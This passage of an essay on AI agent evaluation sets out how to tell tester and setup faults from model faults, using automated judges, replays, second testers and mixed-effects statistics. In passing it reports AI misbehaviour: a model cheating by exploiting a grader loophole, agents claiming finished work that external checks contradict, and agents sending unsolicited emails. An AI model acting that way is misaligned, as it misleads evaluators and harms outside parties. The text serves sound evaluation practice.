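AgentRx generates rules that the agent should have followed, checks each step against them, and gives any violations to a judge model, which was GPT-5 in these tests. Averaged over the 170 runs, it found the right step 54% of the time and the right category 52% of the time. The high figure for cloud faults is due in large part to short logs, which had a median of three steps. A method that gets the category wrong about half the time cannot support claims about individual runs, though newer models may do better.

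These methods are least accurate on some of the categories closest to tester error. The most common cause of the 39 customer-service failures, according to human annotators, was an under-specified request, which accounted for 13 of them. In the two settings that Barke and colleagues break down by category, the automated judge never correctly identified this cause. Anyone relying on its labels would have concluded that under-specified requests caused none of these failures.

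The judge can also mistake an infrastructure fault for an agent error. In one cloud run, a database query failed because of a server problem. The correct label was "System Failure", but the judge chose a different one because the rule checks mostly concerned whether the agent had used the right query and the right group of machines. The judge made the opposite mistake in another run, where an agent wrongly assumed that it had downloaded a document and the judge attributed the failure to a safety block that came much later.

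*MAESTRO* (2026) gives one reason why such mistakes are common. In its tests, 75% of failures produced no system error, only a plausible but unusable answer. Judge models given the same final answer and correct solution disagreed about the detailed cause of failure. The judges did not have the log, so some of the disagreement may come from missing evidence rather than poor judgement.

Labelling errors especially distort the measured share of rare causes. Suppose testers cause 5 of every 100 failures, and a reader recognises 80% of those but also wrongly blames the tester for 10% of the others. She will attribute 13.5 failures to testers, 4 correctly and 9.5 incorrectly. Tester error will then appear to cause almost three times its true share of failures, and about 70% of the failures attributed to it will have other causes.

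The accuracy of two of the schemes is unknown, because neither Nag and colleagues nor Wiedmann and colleagues give a figure for how well their judge's labels match human ones. Some of the AgentAudit labels look wrong. On its trip-planning task, which is a harmless control, the judge classified GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 5 as showing "unsafe compliance", a class for agents that knowingly carry out a malicious instruction. Both models scored at least 90 out of 100 on the same task.

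### Checking the apparatus before the agent

Jarmak recommends ruling out the evaluator and the environment before assigning fault to an agent. A broken dependency, an outdated test file, a missing permission or an unstable test can all make a correct action look wrong. An evaluator can change the agent, harness or environment while keeping the output under test the same, and see whether that output still fails. In the sales run, a reviewer who saw the two refusals in the log would check the database account and find the missing permission before considering the model's arithmetic.

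Under this approach, a program may rank the suspicious steps, group similar failures and propose a cause. A named reviewer must then accept, change or reject it if the label will affect a repair, remove a task, alter a published result or assign responsibility. The record lists the proposal and the signed verdict separately, along with the evidence, the alternatives the reviewer considered and her confidence. Minor failures can keep a provisional automated label.

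The record should also separate observations, such as a refused query, from interpretations, such as an agent's statement that it lacks access. The reviewer still has to check interpretations, including the output from AISI's model A1 attributing its failure to a missing program.

If the evidence fits several causes, the reviewer labels the failure "unresolved" and notes which observation would have settled it. Suppose reviewers attribute 60 of 100 failures to the model and 10 to the tester, and leave 30 unresolved. The tester's share is then between 10% and 40%. If reviewers had to name a cause for every failure, they would report a single figure that depended on how they guessed in the 30 unresolved cases.

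Jarmak also lists 13 places where a fault can enter a system. They include the environment, a check that crashed, and a check that ran properly but could not detect the defect, so the list covers grader faults, which most other schemes leave out. It still has no entry for the person running the trial. A forgotten permission would come under the environment, but an early stop has no obvious place.

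Jarmak describes the support for her method of building categories as limited, because it rests on one observational study and one practitioner's method, and neither is a controlled test of whether her method improves an agent system. Checking the test setup first could also favour the model, since a determined reviewer can find some fault in the setup of almost any long run. The reviewer therefore has to ask of a setup fault, as of an agent error, whether the run would have succeeded without it.

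### A headline that depends on the coding rule

A rule for classifying runs can change a published result even when everyone agrees on what happened in them. In June 2026, METR estimated the 50% time horizon of GPT-5.6 Sol at 11.3 hours, 71 hours or more than 270 hours, depending on how it counted runs in which the model had cheated. METR did not regard the figures as robust.

Counting a cheating run as a failure lowers the time-horizon estimate, counting it as a success raises it, and leaving it out usually gives a value in between. The highest of METR's figures is at least 24 times the lowest. The gap is so wide partly because a time horizon is the task length at which a model's success rate falls to a set level, such as 50%, and that rate can fall slowly as tasks get longer. Suppose the rate drops by five percentage points each time the task length doubles, and a more generous rule adds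 ten points at every length. The model then reaches 50% two doublings later, so its time horizon quadruples.

Cheating should count as failure when measuring how often the model completes the work honestly. Estimating what the model could do if it did not cheat raises a problem like the one with censored runs, because nobody saw an honest attempt finish. Leaving out the cheating runs relies on the same assumption as dropping stopped runs, and that assumption is doubtful if the model cheats mainly on tasks it finds hard.

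Cheating also has more than one cause. The task's author left a loophole in the grader and the model exploited it, so correcting either would have changed the result. If the label recorded only one cause, reviewers would either overlook the model's behavior or leave the loophole open for the next model.

### People who judge their own failures

*Self-serving bias* is the tendency to credit oneself with successes and blame failures on circumstances or other people. A tester with this bias would too often record her own mistakes as the model's. These labels would also be hard to correct, because she may be the only person who knows what she meant to set up. For example, a log can show that the database refused access, but not that she meant to allow it.

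People can also judge AI too favorably. The programmers in METR's first trial believed that AI had made them faster when it had slowed them down. They were judging speed, not the cause of a failure, but a tester with the same confidence in a tool might well blame a failure on her own poor prompt.

Developers who label their own models' failures have a reason to blame the setup. In the Irregular dispute, Anthropic at first emphasised the configuration and later gave more weight to its models' conduct. Independent evaluators can instead be biased towards blaming the model, and Kirgis and colleagues disclosed that their own scepticism posed this risk.

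In a hypothetical example, the tester caused 20 of 100 failures and the model caused 80. A tester who admits to only half of her mistakes reports that the model caused 90. A developer who attributes a quarter of the model's 80 failures to the setup reports that the model caused 60. Both could defend each of their labels, because many failures have a second cause that also passes the counterfactual test.

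A machine judge still has a conflict of interest if it is also one of the models under test. In AgentAudit, Claude Sonnet 5 judged every run, including its own, and received the highest average score, 95.1 out of 100 compared with 80.6 for GPT-5. Nag and colleagues acknowledge this limitation. Without a second judge, nobody can tell how much of Claude's lead came from better performance and how much from the judging. Wiedmann and colleagues avoided the most direct form of the problem by using a judge that was not among the models they tested.

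Readers can therefore better judge how far to trust a label if they know who assigned it. Jarmak's record includes the reviewer's name, so a reader who also knows who ran the trial can see when a tester has judged her own work.

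## Protocols that separate the tester's effect from the model's

A reviewer who labels a failed run can use only the evidence that someone collected. If nobody recorded the agent's permissions or saved its state, even a careful and impartial reviewer may have to label the run "unresolved". Evaluators can collect this evidence by following fixed steps before, during and after each run. *Transect* (2026), a paper on recording long agent evaluations, counts the people who interpret the evidence as part of the evaluation apparatus, so the steps have to cover them as well as the software.

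### Before the run

The tester starts by writing down the claim the run is meant to support. Kapoor and colleagues attribute part of the public dispute over two projects, a compiler written by Claude and a web browser written by GPT-5.2 agents, to the developers not doing this. The results were impressive evidence that agents can work productively for a long time, but less impressive evidence that they can produce software people would want to use.

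The next part of the protocol is the configuration record, which lists the exact model version and provider, the scaffold, prompts and tools, the agent's permissions and network access, the limits on time and tokens, and the versions of the task and grader. It should also include details that look trivial. El Filali and Bedar (2026), in *Towards More Standardized AI Evaluation*, point out that a model trained with a particular chat template, the layout that marks who is speaking, may fail dramatically when a tester sends it plain text.

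A program should read these values from the running system, because a tester who forgot to grant a permission may also record that she granted it. Comparing the record with the plan catches wrong settings, and comparing records with each other catches differences between runs meant to be identical. Neither comparison can show that the plan itself was poor.

The tester then does a dry run of the whole procedure with the same configuration, including the final grading and shutdown. This can expose crashes, missing tools, expired credentials and, as in CRUX's rehearsals, faults in the scaffold. She should use the agent's own account, since a rehearsal under her login could succeed with permissions the agent lacks. She also has to reset the environment afterwards. Anthropic warns that leftover files or exhausted memory can make several runs fail for the same reason, in which case ten failures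 may be no more informative than one.

Every model in a comparison needs the same amount of preparation before the scored runs. A tester who spends a week fitting the scaffold to one model and an afternoon fitting it to another gives the first an advantage.

The last check is a reference solution, a known working output that passes every grader. Anthropic recommends one for each task because it proves that the task is solvable and that the grader accepts a correct answer. A reference solution does not test the agent's side of the setup. In the sales trial, the tester could have entered the correct total into the grader and received a pass even though the agent's account still had no access to the table.

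Testers can check the whole path from login to grade by running an agent that has reliably completed similar tasks. If that agent normally succeeds 95% of the time, it will fail twice in a row by chance in only one of every 400 pairs of runs, so two failures are a good reason to look for a fault in the setup. If no agent has yet completed the task, a person can try the agent's account and tools, or a capable agent can attempt an easier task in the same environment.

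Testers also need to run the grader on answers it should reject, such as a wrong total and an empty file, because a correct solution cannot expose lenient grading. Some faults will still go unnoticed, as the rounding problem in CORE-Bench's grader did.

### During the run

A stopping rule sets when a run ends and how the tester will classify it. A run might end after 60 minutes of working time or five million tokens, whichever comes first, with the clock paused while the agent waits for a person. The rule should also cover crashes. The tester might restart a frozen process once from its saved files and record a second freeze as an infrastructure failure. Fixing the rule in advance keeps testers from cutting off runs that look hopeless or extending those that look promising. The limit may still be too short. The harness should therefore record the time of each success so readers can see how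 the score depends on the limit.

Safety has to override the rule. A tester who sees an agent attacking an outside system should stop it at once, then record the run as censored and note the behaviour that made her stop it. Kapoor and colleagues suggest having a second agent watch for such behaviour, and mention the AI Village, a long-running public experiment in which agents tried to send hundreds of unsolicited emails. The monitor needs the same settings for every model, because its alarms will prompt people to intervene.

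The list of permitted help covers obstacles that are irrelevant to the claim and excludes the work the agent is supposed to do. In a trial of app publishing, the tester might approve two-factor logins and solve CAPTCHAs but refuse to suggest where to look for a lost credential. Scripted replies make the help more uniform. For example, if the agent asks for access that the plan already allows, the tester grants it and writes only "access granted".

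Testers will sometimes go beyond the list, but the run can still be useful. The tester saves the agent's state before sending the message, marks everything afterwards as assisted, and reports the assisted result separately. That way, a pass achieved with a hint isn't counted as unaided.

Kapoor and colleagues ask evaluators to document precisely when, why and how people step in. A useful entry in the intervention log includes the time, the exact words or action, the event that prompted it, and whether the list permitted it. The exact words matter because one suggestion about method can help more than 20 "keep going" messages. Software should record the times and any requests that nobody answered, since a tester who missed a message cannot write it down.

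### After the run

An independent reader examines the log and the output without knowing the model's name, who ran the trial or what verdict that person gave. This catches misread answers and keeps the reader from favouring a well-known model or deferring to a colleague. The reader should receive passes as well as failures, so that they can also find false passes. In *LearnLM* (2024), an evaluation of a version of Google's Gemini adapted for teaching, the researchers took a similar precaution by hiding the systems' identities while they sorted experts' written comments into themes.

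Blinding is harder with agent logs. Software can delete the model's name from the header, but the name may still appear in the model's output, and an experienced reader may recognise the model's style. Evaluators can ask readers to guess the model afterwards and treat the blinding as failed if most of the guesses are right.

The reader should check the final state of the system rather than rely on the agent's description of it. Anthropic points out that an agent may say it has booked a flight, but the outcome depends on whether the reservation exists in the database. Jarmak describes 1,750 runs by four models. One model submitted work in all of its runs, but an external check found that it had solved the task in only 44% of them. Anthropic also advises letting a language-model judge answer "Unknown" when it lacks information, and a human reader needs that option too.

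#### Replay as a causal test

Evaluators can use replays to test whether a suspected fault contributed to a failure. They restore the agent's files, databases and conversation to their state just before the fault, correct only that fault, and let the agent continue. They also run control replays from the same state with the fault left in. The difference between the two success rates estimates how much the fault lowered the agent's chance of success.

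Without the controls, a success after the correction might mean only that the agent was unlucky the first time. Each group also needs several replays. Suppose each group has three, and three of the six replays would succeed whatever the evaluators did. Chance alone would put all three successes in the same group 10% of the time, so that result is weak evidence that the correction helped. With five replays in each group and five successes in all, chance would put every success in the same group less than 1% of the time.

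If the tester stopped a run too soon, the evaluators let it continue under the original stopping rule. To check a pass that followed a hint from the tester, they replay the run from just before the hint and withhold it. An agent that still succeeds in eight out of ten replays probably didn't need the hint.

The timing of a correction can change the result, as it did in Anthropic's replays of Mythos 5. A restored conversation contains any false belief the agent had already formed, so granting access may not help if the agent has concluded that the table does not exist. The replay should therefore start before the fault first had an effect.

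Some runs cannot be restored. A tester cannot return Apple's review queue to its earlier state, and a provider may have changed the model since the original run. Chen, Rabanser and colleagues add in their October 2026 summary of *Emerging Trends in AI Agent Evaluation* that leading developers now release summaries of their models' reasoning instead of the raw text, so outside evaluators may be unable to see what the restored agent believed.

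#### A repeat by a second tester

A second tester sets up the task from the written instructions, in a fresh environment and without seeing the first result. This catches the first tester's setup mistakes and unwritten habits. But a different outcome on a single repeat is weak evidence of tester error. If a model succeeds 60% of the time, two equally good testers will get one pass and one failure 48% of the time. Comparing the two configuration records is often more informative than comparing the grades, because the records can show, for example, that only one tester granted a permission the task required.

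The repeat should follow soon after the original. Kapoor and colleagues warn that solutions and hints accumulate on the internet, so an agent tested six months later may find answers that were not online the first time.

Evaluators should choose which runs to repeat based on the fault, not the outcome. If a model succeeds 60% of the time and evaluators rerun each failure once and keep the new result, its score rises to 60% + 40% × 60% = 84%. When a faulty account invalidates one failed run, evaluators should repeat every run that used the account, including the passes.

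### Crossed assignment

Even careful testers will differ, so a comparison between models has to allow for that. In a *crossed assignment*, every tester runs every model. For example, testers A and B might each run models X and Y 20 times on the same set of tasks.

| | Model X | Model Y | Tester's average |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Tester A** | 14 of 20 (70%) | 12 of 20 (60%) | 65% |
| **Tester B** | 10 of 20 (50%) | 8 of 20 (40%) | 45% |
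| **Model's average** | 60% | 50% | |

Model X scores 10 points higher than model Y with either tester, and tester A gets scores 20 points higher than tester B with either model. If A had run only X and B only Y, the evaluators would have compared 70% with 40% and seen a 30-point gap, 20 points of which came from the testers. If A had run only Y and B only X, they would have concluded that Y was better by 10 points.

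The crossed result is still subject to chance. By the usual approximation, the 95% interval for the model gap runs from −11 to +31 points, so these 80 runs do not establish that X is better. If tester A had instead done 40 runs with X and tester B 40 runs with Y, at the same success rates, the interval would have run from +9 to +51 points, and the evaluators would have been confident about a gap that was mostly due to the testers.

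The confidence interval for an observed gap of 10 points would exclude zero only with about 90 runs in each of the four cells. Evaluators can often use fewer runs if they compare the models task by task. Jarmak recommends such paired comparisons because the differences between two systems vary less than their separate scores when both tend to succeed on the same tasks.

The order of the runs also matters. If A always runs X first, she knows the task better by the time she runs Y, and Y may benefit. Evaluators can randomise the order so that each model comes first about half the time. Hiding the model's name from the tester also helps, where the interface allows it.

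*LearnLM* used a crossed design, in which each participant who played a learner used each system several times and each expert assessed each system several times. Where crossing is impractical, evaluators can randomly assign many testers to each model, which turns the differences between testers into noise. With only one tester per model, no analysis can separate the tester's effect from the model's.

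### A mixed-effects model

With more testers, more tasks and unequal numbers of runs, simple averages are no longer enough. A *mixed-effects model* estimates all the influences together. For model i, task j and tester k, with p as the chance of success, a suitable one is

log(p ÷ (1 − p)) = μ + modelᵢ + taskⱼ + testerₖ + (model × tester)ᵢₖ

The left side is the logarithm of the odds of success, which keeps p between 0 and 1. On the right, μ is an overall level, and each of the next three terms raises or lowers it. The last term is the *interaction*, which accounts for a tester doing unusually well or badly with a particular model.

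The model terms are *fixed effects*, because the evaluators want to compare these particular models. The task and tester terms and the interaction are *random effects*, which the analysis treats as draws from normal distributions centred on zero, estimating how widely each varies. Mobility Engineering Tech's *The Purpose of Mixed-Effects Models in Test and Evaluation* describes the same approach in defence testing, where real operators carry out realistic missions. Random effects can account for day-to-day changes in performance while letting analysts generalise beyond the few days they observed. Similarly, tester terms can account for differences between testers while letting evaluators generalise beyond the people who took part.

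In the example, if we ignore differences between tasks, the odds of success are about 1.5 times higher with model X than with Y, and about 2.3 times higher with tester A than with B.

#### HiBayES

*HiBayES* (Luettgau, Coppock and colleagues at UK AISI, 2025) provides a statistical framework and software for models of this kind. In its Bayesian approach, the analyst states a range of plausible values before seeing the data, and the data then narrow that range. Estimates for related groups also inform one another, which makes the results more stable when each group has fewer than about 20 data points.

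In one example, Luettgau and colleagues use GAIA, a set of 165 tasks for AI agents at three levels of difficulty. They ran four language models, two of them at several levels of reasoning effort, and collected 11,650 observations. Their equation has terms for the language model, difficulty, reasoning effort and task, but not for the tester. They say the framework can estimate the effects of testing conditions, so a tester term would be a natural addition.

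Claude 3.5 Sonnet, for example, scored about 47% on 1,257 coding questions and 84% on 6,768 reasoning questions. Pooling all the answers gives roughly 78%, because most of the questions tested reasoning, while the hierarchical estimate is midway between the two scores. Similarly, if one tester does most of the runs, the pooled score mainly reflects that tester.

The framework's starting assumptions need care when there are few testers. In the GAIA example, Luettgau and colleagues assume in advance that the spread between difficulty levels is small, with a scale of 0.1 in log-odds, or about 2.5 percentage points near a success rate of 50%. Testers A and B differ by 0.83 in log-odds. If an evaluator used the same assumption for testers, the analysis would treat such a difference as almost impossible and shrink the estimate of it. Luettgau and colleagues recommend checking what the starting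 assumptions imply before fitting the model, which should expose the problem.

They judge two models to perform equally well when the 95% interval for one lies entirely inside the interval for the other. This is unsafe with scarce data, because two or three runs produce an interval so wide that it contains almost any other. It is safer to estimate the difference between the models and check whether every value in its interval is too small to matter.

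#### What a small study cannot identify

Two testers are too few to estimate how much testers differ in general. Even if the evaluators knew the effects of A and B exactly, the 95% interval for the spread between testers would run from 0.45 to 32 times the estimate, compared with 0.69 to 1.83 times for ten testers. Evaluators with only two testers should therefore treat them as fixed effects and limit their conclusions to those two people.

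The interaction between tester and model is even harder to estimate. In the example, the gap between models is 10 points for both testers, so there is no sign that either tester suits one model better. But the 95% interval for the difference between those gaps is ±42 points, so an interaction large enough to reverse the ranking for one tester could easily go undetected.

If each tester runs each model once on each task, the evaluators can estimate the average effects of model, task and tester. To distinguish an effect specific to one combination of the three from chance, they must repeat that combination. Most of the hand-run trials consist of a single run, which is too little to estimate any of these effects.

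### How well tested the steps are

The published guides address different kinds of evaluation. Kapoor and colleagues write about long, one-off trials and base their advice on their own first trial and a survey of ten others. They allow human help because they want to find the upper limit of what agents can do. Anthropic's guide draws on internal work and customers' experience and concentrates on automated tests, so it includes little about testers. Both groups recommend reading logs, but neither recommends having several people run each model.

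Chen and colleagues, writing for the field as a whole, say that an evaluator must examine the agent's entire course of action, whereas Anthropic finds it often better to grade what an agent produced than the path it took. The two positions are compatible if testers grade the outcome and use the log to check whether the grade is valid. Chen and colleagues also suggest that agreement between evaluators with different approaches can increase confidence, and that disagreement can expose vague definitions. This gives general support for using a second tester, but it is not a test of that practice.

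The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has also drafted practices for automated benchmarks. According to Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026), they cover choosing objectives and benchmarks, running the evaluation, and analyzing and reporting the results.

| Step | Support for it |
|---|---|
| Recorded configuration | Experiments show that settings change scores. The value of keeping the record rests on judgement and on cases such as the Irregular tests |
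| Dry run | Cases in which rehearsals exposed faults |
| Reference solution | Audits have found the kinds of fault it targets. How many it would catch is a matter of judgement |
| Fixed stopping rule | Experiments with token budgets, but not with testers who choose when to stop |
| Permitted help and timed log | Experiments show that feedback raises scores. The list and the log rest on judgement |
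| Blind reading | *LearnLM* used it for comments. Its value for agent logs rests on judgement |
| Replay | Direct experiments, including Shen and colleagues' restarts and Anthropic's replays |
| Second tester | Judgement |
| Crossed assignment and mixed-effects model | Long use in other fields, and statistical tests on AI benchmarks without a tester term |

The statistical tests in the last row are encouraging. *Why Hierarchical Structure Matters for Uncertainty Quantification in Agentic AI Evaluation* compared four ways of calculating uncertainty. On an agent benchmark, the hierarchical Bayesian model's estimates of the effect of reasoning were four times less sensitive to the amount of data than those from resampling whole groups of results. The paper also promotes the HiBayES software, so an independent comparison would be more convincing.

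*Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, 2026), published by NIST, uses a related method, mixed models, to divide the variation in benchmark results among its sources. NIST reports that well-specified mixed models gave accuracy estimates similar to those of simpler methods and estimated the uncertainty more efficiently. Mixed models also rest on more assumptions, some of which analysts can check.

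### What the steps cost

Writing down the configuration, the stopping rule and the permitted help takes minutes, and software can do most of the logging, so these steps are worth taking even for a single run. Crossing the testers does not have to add runs. The example uses 40 runs per model with or without crossing, and the extra work is in teaching both testers both setups.

The runs can be expensive. Eighty runs would cost $80,000 if each cost $1,000, as the App Store trial did, but $800 at the $10 average of AISI's long cyber runs. If each run takes half an hour of a tester's attention, the 80 runs also need 40 hours of staff time. Chen and colleagues report that evaluating several agents on ExploitBench, a security benchmark, cost tens of thousands of dollars in model credits, not counting engineering work. They warn that rising costs may determine which independent evaluators can take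 part.

Replay is the step evaluators most need to limit. Running five corrected replays and five controls for each of the example's 36 failures would add 360 runs, or 4.5 times the original number, although a replay that starts late in a run is shorter than a full run. Evaluators can replay only the failures that would change the conclusion, plus a random sample of the other failures and of the passes.

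Evaluators can also check testers with fewer resources by using tasks whose outcomes are predictable. Luettgau and colleagues found that on most GAIA tasks a model either passed every attempt or failed every attempt. Such tasks do little to rank models, but they are good controls for testers. If a tester records a failure with an agent that always passes the task, the tester or the setup is the likely cause, and the rate of these failures estimates e. Similarly, the rate of recorded passes on tasks that the agent always fails estimates h. In 20 control runs on tasks the agent always passes, a tester who loses a quarter of all successes would almost certainly record at least one failure, but one who loses 5% would record none 36% of the time. Easy controls may also miss the mistakes that testers make on long and confusing tasks.

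Evaluators could instead automate the setup and stopping, which would remove most of the differences between testers. But a single mistake would then affect every run, as it did when several developers' models ran in Irregular's misconfigured environment. A second tester who copies the first tester's configuration file also copies any mistakes in it, so her run checks the setup only if she builds her own from the instructions.

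### A sample record

The hypothetical record below describes a sales run that resembles the one at the start but followed most of the protocol. Nobody compared the actual configuration with the plan, and the tester skipped the trial with a known-capable agent and rehearsed under the wrong login, so the missing permission went unnoticed before the run.

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Run | Number 17, model X, tester A |
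| Claim | Model X, in this scaffold, can total a quarter's sales from the company database |
| Planned configuration | Read access to the sales table, no internet access |
| Actual configuration, saved by software at 09:58 | No read access to the sales table, no internet access. Nobody compared this with the plan before the start |
| Checks before the run | The dry run passed, but under tester A's own login. The grader accepted the correct total and rejected a wrong total and an empty file. Tester A skipped the known-capable agent to save time |
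| Stopping rule | 30 minutes of working time, with the clock paused while the agent waits for a reply |
| Permitted help | Granting any access in the plan. No hints about method |
| Timeline | 10:00 start. 10:02 and 10:03 database refuses two queries. 10:04 agent asks for access and the clock pauses. 10:14 tester A ends the run |
| Interventions | None before the stop. One request unanswered for ten minutes |
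| Tester's verdict | Fail |
| Blind reader's finding | No answer to grade. The run ended with 26 minutes of working time left. Suspected causes are the missing access and the unanswered request |
| Replays from 10:01 | No access and no reply, stopped after ten minutes of waiting: 0 of 5 succeeded. Access present from 10:01: 5 of 5. Access granted when the agent asked: 5 of 5 |
| Second tester | Tester B followed the same instructions, granted read access and recorded a pass after six minutes |
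| Attribution | Tester A, for the missing permission and for ending the run with a request unanswered. Correcting either would probably have led to success. No evidence of a model error |
| Confidence and reviewer | High. Signed by reviewer C, who ran none of the trials |
| Effect on the score | Run 17 is void and does not become a pass. Runs 16 to 20 used the same account, so the testers will repeat all five, whatever their results |
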